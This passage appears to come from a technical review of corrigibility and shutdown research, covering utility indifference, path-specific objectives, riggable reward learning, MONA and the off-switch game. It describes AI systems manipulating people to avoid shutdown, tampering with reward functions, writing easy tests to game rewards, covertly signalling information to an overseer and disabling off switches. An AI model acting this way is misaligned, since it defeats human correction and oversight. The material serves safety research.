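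The same discussion includes a simpler example, in which the agent has no influence over the button at all. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button goes down, a staple is worth β if it doesn't, and anything else is worth 0. The sensible rule is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns (α + β)/2 on average. But the objective scores a policy as

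½ × ( α × probability of a paperclip + β × probability of a staple )

and the coin has dropped out. The agent sees heads, but in the model it uses for scoring, the intervention sets the button without regard to the coin. If α = 3 and β = 2, the objective gives 1.5 to making a paperclip every time and only 1.25 to the sensible rule. The agent always makes paperclips and really earns 1.5, when it could have earned 2.5.

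The participants disagreed about whether this is a fault. One argued that the coin matters only through the button, so an agent meant to ignore effects through the button should ignore the coin. Another replied that ignoring one's influence on the button is different from ignoring evidence about it. If people are already reaching for the button, a well-designed agent would conclude that something is wrong and start to shut down safely, without trying to hurry or stop them.

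Stuart Armstrong offered an alternative in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. Here *a* is the agent's act, *b* is the state of the button, and *e* is the evidence the agent already has.

Ordinary expected utility: Σ_b P(b | a, e) × E[ U | a, b, e ]

Armstrong's version: Σ_b P(b | e) × E[ U | a, b, e ]

The only change is that the probability of a button press no longer depends on the act, though it still depends on the evidence. If that evidence includes the coin, an agent that sees heads gives the press a probability of 1 and makes a paperclip. So an agent using Armstrong's formula can respond to signs of the coming answer, while one using Taylor and Olah's cannot.

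Computing P(b | e), however, requires an assumption about how the agent will act. A reply to Armstrong supposes that it is computed by assuming the agent acts randomly, and that random actions would never lead anyone to press the button. The agent would then be certain that nobody will press it. Checking the button would have no value to the agent, and it would devote no resources to doing so, even if its actual behavior made a press likely.

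Armstrong suggested that the agent update on each act after taking it, so that it would start to watch the button once it had done something provocative. A reply objected that the agent might not stay that way, since it could do better by its present standards if it rewrote itself to keep its original probabilities. A later comment raised the improbability drive again. Because Armstrong's formula conditions on the state of the button, an agent could enter a lottery, arrange for the button to be pressed unless it wins, and count on having won whenever the button isn't pressed.

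### Bad bets

Ignoring the link between an answer and its causes also makes an agent easy to exploit. Taylor pointed out that the agent with the die acts as if whether people want to press the button has no effect on whether it gets pressed. Anyone with ordinary beliefs can offer the agent bets that look good only on that assumption.

For example, someone might offer the assistant a bet that gains it 3 points if the person's reply doesn't match their preference and loses it 2 points if it does. The reply matches nine times in ten, so the bet loses 1.5 points on average. A causally indifferent assistant, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two replies, treats the reply and the preference as independent. It calculates the probability of a mismatch as 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, expects to gain 0.4 points, and accepts the bet.

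Utility indifference leads to bad bets for a different reason, since the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. According to *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, it would stake a million paperclips against one on not being shut down, however likely the shutdown. The post proves that no adjustment of the method can avoid such problems entirely. It sets out two conditions:

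- *Sane pure bets:* if two acts make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference:* if one act has the higher expected utility given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that act.

In the proof, an agent bets on a war between Northland and Southland, and a winning bet pays 1. A courier carries the bet to one of the two countries and charges 0.1 if it is against the country he visits. He also argues for peace so well that the country he visits has only a 10 percent chance of winning.

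| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

By the first condition, the agent prefers the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. By the second condition, it prefers the third row to the second and the first to the fourth, because the preferred row in each pair is 0.1 better whoever wins. These preferences form a cycle, so an agent with consistent preferences must violate one of the conditions, and utility indifference violates the first.

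One commenter instead rejects the first condition. An AI might have two plans that each leave almost no chance of a shutdown, one because it works openly with people and the other because it uses a virus to make them love the AI. If the virus plan gets results sooner, the first condition requires the AI to prefer that plan.

Taylor's other objection is that if people try to press the button after the intervention and it fails to go down, they may try to stop the agent by force. The first term of the agent's utility covers these cases, so the agent has a reason to prevent the resistance beforehand, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. The intervention removes the incentive to influence the button, but the agent still has a reason to influence people's attitudes, because they affect it in other ways.

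### Whether the person can give a good answer

A poorly informed human may give the wrong instruction. Carey and Everitt find that a utility-indifferent agent need not make sure that it receives the correct instruction, and that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

In the running example, suppose the person hasn't seen either version, and the assistant can give up half a point to show them a preview that makes their reply fully reliable. An ordinary assistant expects 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5 from asking and showing the preview, compared with 8 from asking alone, so it shows the preview. A causally indifferent assistant would lose half a point and gain nothing, because the preview can only improve how the person arrives at a reply, and the intervention has replaced that process with a constant.

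Carey and Everitt identify conditions under which both methods behave well. Their standard, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down when instructed to. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, given the information they have. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the human no worse off than a neutral baseline, which rules out agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

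Proposition 16 covers utility indifference, with a shutdown utility that penalises the agent heavily enough for continuing to run. It requires four things:

1. Every first-stage policy that maximises E[ N | H=1 ] leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such first stage, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Both instructions remain possible under every policy.
4. Every policy is cautious.

The resulting agent meets a weaker version of the standard, which only requires it to obey shutdown instructions the human might actually give. Proposition 17 covers causal indifference and requires less. The optimal policies must ensure vigilance and caution when the penalty is large enough, and at least one obedient policy must exist. The agent then meets the full standard, because the objective already evaluates its response to a shutdown instruction set by intervention.

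Both propositions assume that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption that an agent indifferent to the instruction will leave the human vigilant. This is plausible when misleading people takes effort and benefits the agent only through what they say, since an indifferent agent then has no reason to do it. The assumption fails when misleading people is useful to the agent for some other reason.

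Carey and Everitt give an example of such a failure. A human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent a small bonus that doesn't depend on the instruction. Both the utility-indifferent and the causally indifferent agent take the bonus, however small it is, and then obey whatever the human says. Sometimes the human wants a shutdown but, because of the manipulation, doesn't ask for it. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given 0.

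## Objectives that remove only the agent's influence on the human

Intervening on the reply removes its value as evidence along with the agent's influence. A more selective method would remove the agent's influence but leave the reply's other causes in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes such a method, which scores an action only on effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Causal indifference is a special case of this method. In the general version, the value of a question depends on which variables the designers choose to protect.

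### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a delicate part and a robust part. A variable is delicate when a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no acceptable way to rank them. Other variables are delicate because the law forbids steering them, as with the market price of an asset, or because the agent could disable whatever enforces the reward. The agent may use the robust part freely for its own ends.

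The aim is to leave the agent with no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part. In Everitt and colleagues' terminology, an agent has this incentive on a variable when controlling the variable is a means to gain utility. Such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

The reply in the running example lies on such a path, because asking brings a reply, the reply guides the delivery, and the delivery determines the score. Once the delivery rule is settled, an assistant that asks a neutral question therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the reply, just as it would if it steered the person toward a particular answer, because the definition covers causing a reply as well as changing its content. An objective that removes every such incentive on the reply also removes the reason to ask.

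### How the objective scores an action

The method has four steps:

1. Mark some variables, together called Z, as delicate.
2. Choose a default action ā, and assume a policy π for the agent's later decisions.
3. Work out the value Z would have taken if the agent had done ā. Call this Z_ā.
4. Score the action a that the agent is really considering, with Z_ā in place of whatever a would have done to Z.

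Equation 5 of the paper, with its subscripts written as arguments, is

PSO(a) = U(a, π, Z_ā)

where PSO stands for the path-specific objective and U for total utility. Strictly, the objective also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this is the same for every a and doesn't affect which one is best.

Both the real action and the default meet the same background factors, so the same person, with the same preference and the same tendency to misspeak, appears in both calculations. Z_ā is therefore what this person would have said or thought under the default. An intervention such as do(H=h) puts in a constant instead. The substituted value also replaces the real one everywhere downstream, including in what the agent expects to observe later. (Some other objectives put the default into the goal only and leave the observations alone.)

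Designers have to estimate Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it.

| Method | Value put in for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what a trusted default policy would have led to | the designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | what a rule for its usual development predicts | the designers know how it tends to change |
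| Fixed state | its value at the start | the designers can record it and expect little change |

The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive comes back. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. They warn that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot measure path-specific effects. The scored case combines consequences of two different actions, and no real trial contains both, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

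### If the reply is delicate

The figures in this part and the next come from equation 5. Suppose the designers mark the reply as delicate and choose silence as the default. There is no reply under the default, so the objective scores a case without one, even if the assistant asks. If it asks, the assistant expects to lose 1 point, hear nothing and deliver A, for a score of 5. Not asking scores 6. The value of asking is therefore −1, and the argument against asking is correct.

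Now suppose the default policy asks the neutral question. The scored case contains the person's reply whatever the assistant does, so silence scores 9 and asking scores 8. The assistant stays silent to save the fee, so no reply actually comes. If the person wants B and would have said so, silence scores 10 under the objective, as if the assistant had heard "B" and delivered it. In fact, the assistant hears nothing, delivers A and gets 0. On average it gets 6, which is 3 less than it expected and 2 less than it would have got by asking.

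A path-specific objective does at least give the assistant guidance when the reply fails to arrive, which causal indifference did not. The objective applies separately to each decision and replaces only the delicate values that come after that decision. By the time the assistant chooses which version to deliver, the missing reply is an ordinary observation, so it delivers the version that is more likely to be right.

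No choice of default policy makes the question worth asking. If the default policy asks with probability p, the assistant's expected score is 6 + 3p if it stays silent and 5 + 3p if it asks. Asking is always worse by the 1-point fee, because the reply in the scored case never depends on what the assistant does.

These expectations also depend on the method of estimation. If a state baseline used only the fact that 58 percent of people say "A", it would insert replies unrelated to what this particular person wants. Those replies would be useless for the delivery, so the scores would again be 6 and 5. A fixed state gives the same two scores because there is no reply at the start.

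Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, show a similar loss in the second of two games, where the agent has information to convey. The first is a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and an opponent wants to attack only a weak one. Without a safeguard, a weak signaller learns to defend its position to look strong. Cutting the arrow from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision in the causal diagram makes the signaller honest. In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the other player bets on it. The signaller scores only through that bet, and one time in ten it can score more by misleading the other player. With the arrow cut, nothing the signaller does affects its score, so every policy is equally good and it learns nothing. The method rules out teaching, persuading and coordinating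 as well as deceiving.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results from shielding, which keeps the ordinary objective but accepts a new policy only if a check finds no deception in it. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. Shielding should also preserve the value of a neutral question, since asking one gives nobody a false belief. However, the check goes through every possible situation, which is feasible in small games but might not be in larger ones. The method also has to start from a policy already known to be safe.

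### If the preference is delicate

The designers could instead protect the person's preference and treat the reply as robust. A neutral question doesn't change which version the person wants, so the preference under the default matches the person's actual preference. The reply now depends on the assistant's actual action, so it arrives only if the assistant asks. Asking scores 8 and silence scores 6, so the value of asking is 2 and the assistant asks.

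Protecting the potential answer gives the same figures. The assistant cannot gain by changing that answer, but it has to ask to hear it. Setting the potential answer by intervention made the value of asking −1. A path-specific objective instead uses the answer this person would have given anyway, which is still good evidence about the preference.

These figures assume that asking a person what they want does not change it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that this holds in general. They review evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though both describe the same odds. They conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. An objective that treats the preference as delicate would leave any change caused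 by asking out of the score.

Treating the reply as robust may let manipulation back in, depending on how the score is calculated. For example, an assistant that delivers A without asking could use either of two sales pitches, neither of which carries a penalty. The first makes the person actually prefer A. The second leaves the preference unchanged but gets the person to say afterwards that they wanted A.

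| Plan | Scored on the preference, nothing protected | Scored on the preference, preference delicate | Scored on the person's words, preference delicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver A without asking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask and follow the reply | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pitch that changes the preference | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Pitch that changes only the words | 6 | 6 | 10 |

If the score depends only on the person's preference, protecting that preference is enough, because the assistant earns nothing extra by changing the person's mind or words. A leading question that always got the reply "A" would score 5, because the assistant would pay the fee and learn nothing. If the score depends on the person's words, the pitch that changes them earns 10, and the assistant uses it instead of the question. So this arrangement keeps the question's value without rewarding manipulation only if the designers can calculate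 the score from the preference itself, which they cannot observe and would have to model.

Designers who have only the person's feedback might mark that as delicate too, with delivering A and no pitch as the default. The score then uses the person's feedback on A even when the assistant delivers B. Every delivery scores 6, so the assistant has no reason to find out which version is right.

Designers could avoid this by treating the version and the pitch as separate variables and cutting only the arrow from the pitch to the feedback, since path-specific effects, as Judea Pearl defined them, can exclude single arrows in a diagram. The score would then use the feedback the person would have given on the version they received if there had been no pitch. With the preference protected as well, asking and following the reply scores 8 and either pitch scores 6. But it may be hard to separate the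 version from the pitch, especially if the assistant is delivering a piece of writing that includes a case for its own merits. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a real situation into variables, and that deciding which of them are delicate is an ethical choice.

### Using an answer without asking for it

An agent with no incentive to change something can still respond when that thing changes. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a small simulation in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is always open and gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward in itself but opens the short path.

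An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and takes the short path, for a return of 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed, every action is scored as if the person were still on the path. Barging then doesn't help, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

The experiment also included a path-specific agent with a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. This agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, which is now open, and its average return rises to 1.43. On a separate scale that deducts 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent scores −1, the reliable path-specific agent 1 and the error-prone one 0.9. The low returns on the original scale are intended, because the original reward leaves out the harm to the person.

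An assistant whose designers mark the reply as delicate would treat a volunteered answer the same way. If the person says "B" unprompted, and this is as reliable as a reply to the neutral question, the assistant delivers B. This improves on an objective that sets the reply by intervention, which leads the assistant to ignore a reply that is only evidence.

The assistant would even give up points to read what the person has already said. Suppose one person in five sends a message unprompted, and checking for messages lowers the score by half a point. Checking doesn't affect what people write, so any message that would exist under the default also exists in the scored case. The assistant expects 6 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 6.1 from checking and 6 from not checking, so it checks. It still won't send a question of its own, even though asking everyone would raise its real average to 8.

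### Influence without an incentive

Path-specific objectives remove an agent's incentive to influence people, but the agent may still change their preferences as a side effect. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) contrasts these objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing people's preferences relative to a baseline. A penalised agent tries to keep preferences at the baseline, so it might stop someone from developing a new interest. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to change preferences or to preserve them.

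For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet.

Their second experiment uses a simulation in which stability fails. Recommendation systems show articles to ten types of user and score a point for each click. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who click become more likely to return. The researchers marked users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But none stopped the drift, which occurred to some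 extent even when the system chose articles at random. A system that predicts clicks well also shows people more of the same topics, so it changes their interests faster whether or not it gains from the change. Ward and colleagues therefore caution that path-specific objectives don't help with echo chambers.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the problem can be worse than side effects. They consider an earlier version of the method, from the same line of work as *Agent Incentives*, which scores a system on what people would have done if their opinions had not changed. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for a new player so as to sell expensive weapons. A longsword and a flashier, more expensive mace are equally good. If the player loses to someone with the mace, the player comes to overrate the mace and also starts learning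 how to use one.

The designers want the system to predict sales as if the player had gained the new skill but kept the old ranking of the weapons. But ranking and skill always change together, so the system never observes a player with the new skill and the old ranking. Its data fit two explanations equally well: players buy the mace because they overrate it, or because they have learned to use it. If the system adopts the explanation based on skill, restoring the old ranking doesn't change its predictions, so it keeps promoting the mace.

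In the discussion of the post, the researchers who developed the method agreed that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially when that variable and the utility are statistically related. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger goes further, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researchers conceded that there might be subtleties still to work out.

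The criticism applies directly to the arrangement that protects the preference and leaves the reply robust. A question is useful there only because the reply and the preference carry information about each other, which is the kind of relationship Armstrong and Gorman warn about. Suppose the assistant learns its model from experience, and every pitch it has tried changed both what people wanted and what they said, so that it has never seen someone's words change while their preference stayed the same. Its model might then attribute the high scores to the words, and protecting the preference would not remove the incentive to use the pitch. An assistant with an accurate causal model would avoid this mistake.

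Another commenter describes a case where the method does help. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the visitor leaves after declining one. Visitors click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40 percent of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Pandas therefore bring an average of 2 clicks and cats about 0.97. A system that ignores its effect on opinions predicts only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats. The commenter adds that if every available post changed people's opinions, no method of choosing among them could avoid changing those opinions.

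### Applications to human feedback

Ward and colleagues apply the same analysis to training from human ratings. People have to see an output before they can rate it, so the system can influence the rater even in a single exchange. Ward and colleagues propose a path-specific objective that ignores effects passing through the user's preferences, and they leave extending it to several time steps and to realistic settings for future work.

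More recent research suggests that some trade-off between limiting influence and keeping the system useful is hard to avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when an AI system can change what people want. Each may permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence is mixed for every proposed defence against manipulation, and efforts to minimise the risk could make systems less useful. In the running example, protecting the reply makes the assistant less useful because it never asks.

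*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries a related method on language models. It trains an agent to choose each step by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, without counting rewards from later steps. The paper proves that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. It describes the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which is scored on a frozen model of the user's opinions, as a special case of the method. The agent can still gain by manipulating the overseer's approval of its current step, for example by making a bad action look promising.

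In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very easy tests, which brought high rewards for poor code. With MONA, its rewards were lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The model learned to convey nationality through the wording of the summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

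But when the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of a model made after reading the summaries, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model through the summary's tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the default is that the agent rejects any update to its goal. Each action gets the value it would have under that default, even if the agent accepts the update, and accepting adds a small bonus. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving up value to prevent an update. It would also gain nothing by giving up value to ask a question whose only use was to prompt one.

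## Objectives with a fixed target that answers give evidence about

An agent that cannot change its goal can still have a reason to ask about it if the goal is a hidden fact and people's answers are evidence of that fact. Asking a patient where it hurts doesn't change the illness, but the answer helps the doctor choose a treatment.

The running example already has this form, with the person's preference as the hidden fact, so the neutral question is worth the full 2, and a leading question that always gets the reply "A" still scores only 5. The objective requires no intervention on the reply and no protected variables, but the learning process must treat replies purely as evidence. Many methods of learning a goal from people do not treat replies this way.

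### Discovering a goal or choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that takes the complete history of an agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each candidate reward function. They define three terms:

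- *Uninfluenceable:* the environment settles how probable each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.
- *Unriggable:* the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever policy it follows.
- *Riggable:* some policies shift that average.

Writing R for a reward function and μ for a possible environment, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

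P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history).

The agent's actions appear only in the last factor, where they affect what it finds out. A Bayesian agent can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction on average, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In the paper's example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent for advice, and whatever that parent says becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child gets a reward of 10 for banking if that is the goal, and 1 for medicine if that is the goal. The rule for learning stays the same, but whether following it counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

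Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals which of two worlds the child lives in, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the career, so the process is riggable. The child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her lowered the reward by one point under either goal, since the child would still get 9, against 1 from asking the father. Yet with either goal held fixed, asking the father would have earned one more point. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

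In the middle case, the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't change the expected result by choosing whom to ask. The process is therefore unriggable, but it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain of banking, while asking the father makes the child certain of medicine, in each case without knowing the other parent's view. For both answers to be evidence about a fact of the environment, banking and medicine would each have to be the correct career in that same world, so no such fact can exist.

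In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

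### Questions that choose the goal

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example with a robot on a small grid. The money is one step north of the robot, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and a robot that asks nobody keeps giving equal weight to the two reward functions. These details are enough to calculate the value of asking.

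| What the robot believes | Best plan that includes asking | Score with asking | Score without | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career | ask the father, follow the answer | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | ask the father, follow the answer | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
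| Both will say "doctor" | ask the father, take the stethoscope | 0.7 | 4.9 | −4.2 |

In the first row, the answer is worth 0.5 as information and the detour subtracts 0.2. In the last two rows, the robot knows every answer in advance, so no question can inform it, yet the questions have by far the largest values in the table. They help or harm the robot by changing its goal. When the mother will say "banker", the robot walks over to get an answer it already knows. When both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money. It then scores −0.1 by the goal it knows they would have given it, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

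Armstrong and colleagues judge the robots by the mother's answer, and in the second row the father's answer gives no evidence about hers. By that standard, the robot that asks the father scores 2.45, while taking the money without asking anyone would average 4.9. Asking therefore lowers the score by 2.45, even though the second row looks as good as the first and the question appears to add 0.3.

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having it use the answers people would have given under a default policy. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to get a great deal right beforehand.

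### Direct learning

A more direct way to get an uninfluenceable process is to define the goal as whatever the person intends, and to treat everything the person says or does as evidence about it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this direct learning in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a robot pushes objects around a grid for a user who wants diamonds in a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the robot comes by, but the robot can also change the reward function itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A direct learner that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. It has no reason to change the reward function itself, because doing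 so wouldn't change what the user intends.

Their Claim 4 states that, under three assumptions, a direct learner's only instrumental goal in influencing people's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. The proof uses the causal influence diagram, where every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions. Influencing the data can therefore increase reward only by informing those actions, and the data are informative only about the intended reward function.

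Showing the person a preview of both versions fits this description. A direct learner, unlike a causally indifferent assistant, gives up the half point to show the preview because it makes the person's reply more reliable.

Claim 4 fails in a different way for each assumption we drop. One assumption is that the data are private to the agent, meaning they don't directly affect the outside world. Suppose instead that a reply of "A" also releases extra funds worth 10 points, whichever version the person wants. The neutral question is now worth 8 + 0.58 × 10 = 13.8 points, and the leading question is worth 5 + 10 = 15. So the assistant leads the person to say "A", although it learns nothing from the reply.

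Another assumption is that the data carry no information about how the world will develop. If people who prefer B are also more likely to be out when a delivery arrives, the reply helps the assistant plan its route, and the assistant may collect data for that purpose. This kind of incentive could be harmful. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in a related design, an agent might tamper with its own reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

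The remaining assumption is that rewards don't depend on the data. When they do, as in the sales pitch example, the assistant produces the words that earn reward and doesn't ask the question.

Even with all three assumptions, a direct learner depends heavily on its designers for a prior over what the person might intend and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each reply under each possible intention. The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience, because it never observes the intention or the rewards that follow from it. Designers can derive one by assuming that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals, but Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. An assistant that wrongly believed replies to the leading question to be 90 percent reliable would expect 8 from asking it but get 5. It would choose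 the leading question over the neutral one if asking it carried even a slightly smaller penalty, and nothing it observed afterwards would expose the error.

### The off-switch game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a well-known form of direct learning, is a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off.

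The robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, leaving the person to approve it or switch the robot off. A rational person approves when U is positive and otherwise uses the switch, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The gain from waiting, compared with the best thing the robot could do alone, is

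value of deferring = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

This gain equals the value of learning U before choosing, so it can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the comparison with the value of information. The robot gets this value without learning U, because a rational person makes the choice the robot would make if it knew U.

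The running example can be recast as an off-switch game. The plan is to deliver A, a veto means that the person gets B, and U is A's score minus B's. U is then +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Deferring to a person who never errs yields 6 on average, and delivering A without asking yields 2, so deferring is worth 4, the expected value of perfect information. A person who errs one time in ten approves a good plan with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Deferring to that person yields 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5, so it is worth 3, the same as the neutral question, or 2 after the 1-point fee.

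Waiting has value only because the person's choice gives evidence about U. If lightning, or an intervention, vetoed the plan 42 percent of the time regardless of the person's preference, waiting would yield 0.58 × 2 = 1.16, less than the 2 from going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot never strictly prefers to wait if it models the person as this kind of random event.

### Confident agents and people who make mistakes

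Deferring becomes less valuable as the assistant becomes surer of what the person wants. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that the person wants A, deferring to someone who never errs is worth only 0.5. If the person errs one time in ten, deferring yields 8.5 and going ahead yields 9, so deferring is worth −0.5 and the assistant would rather bypass the switch.

With the same beliefs and the same person, the neutral question had a value of information of 0 before its fee. Deferring can do worse because the assistant must follow the person's verdict, whereas an assistant that only asks can ignore an unconvincing "B" and deliver A. The guarantee that free information never hurts therefore still applies to asking a person who makes mistakes, but not to deferring to them.

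Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, the passenger's judgement is poor, and showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², they derive

value of deferring = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |m| × (probability of a correction).

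Responsiveness is how much a small rise in U increases the person's chance of approving. A correction is any verdict that overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections don't strike at random, and the second is the loss it would expect if they did. The robot defers when it is uncertain and the person is perceptive, but not when it is confident and the person is erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

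In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it more deferential but less useful, because it gets worse at picking a plan to propose. The loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person's verdict is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

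*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and may overrule them. If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from being overruled, but the gain takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence.

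### When the agent's model is wrong

All these results assume that the agent's beliefs are sound. An assistant that starts out 95 percent sure of A when the evidence supports only 60 percent will calculate that asking is worth −1. It will therefore not ask, and will average 6, whereas asking and following the reply would have averaged 8. A wrong prior can remove the agent's reason to ask the question that would have corrected it.

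Milli and colleagues tested robots that were wrong about which features of an outcome people care about. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still outperformed a robot that simply followed orders. Robots that missed some relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than that robot. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying.

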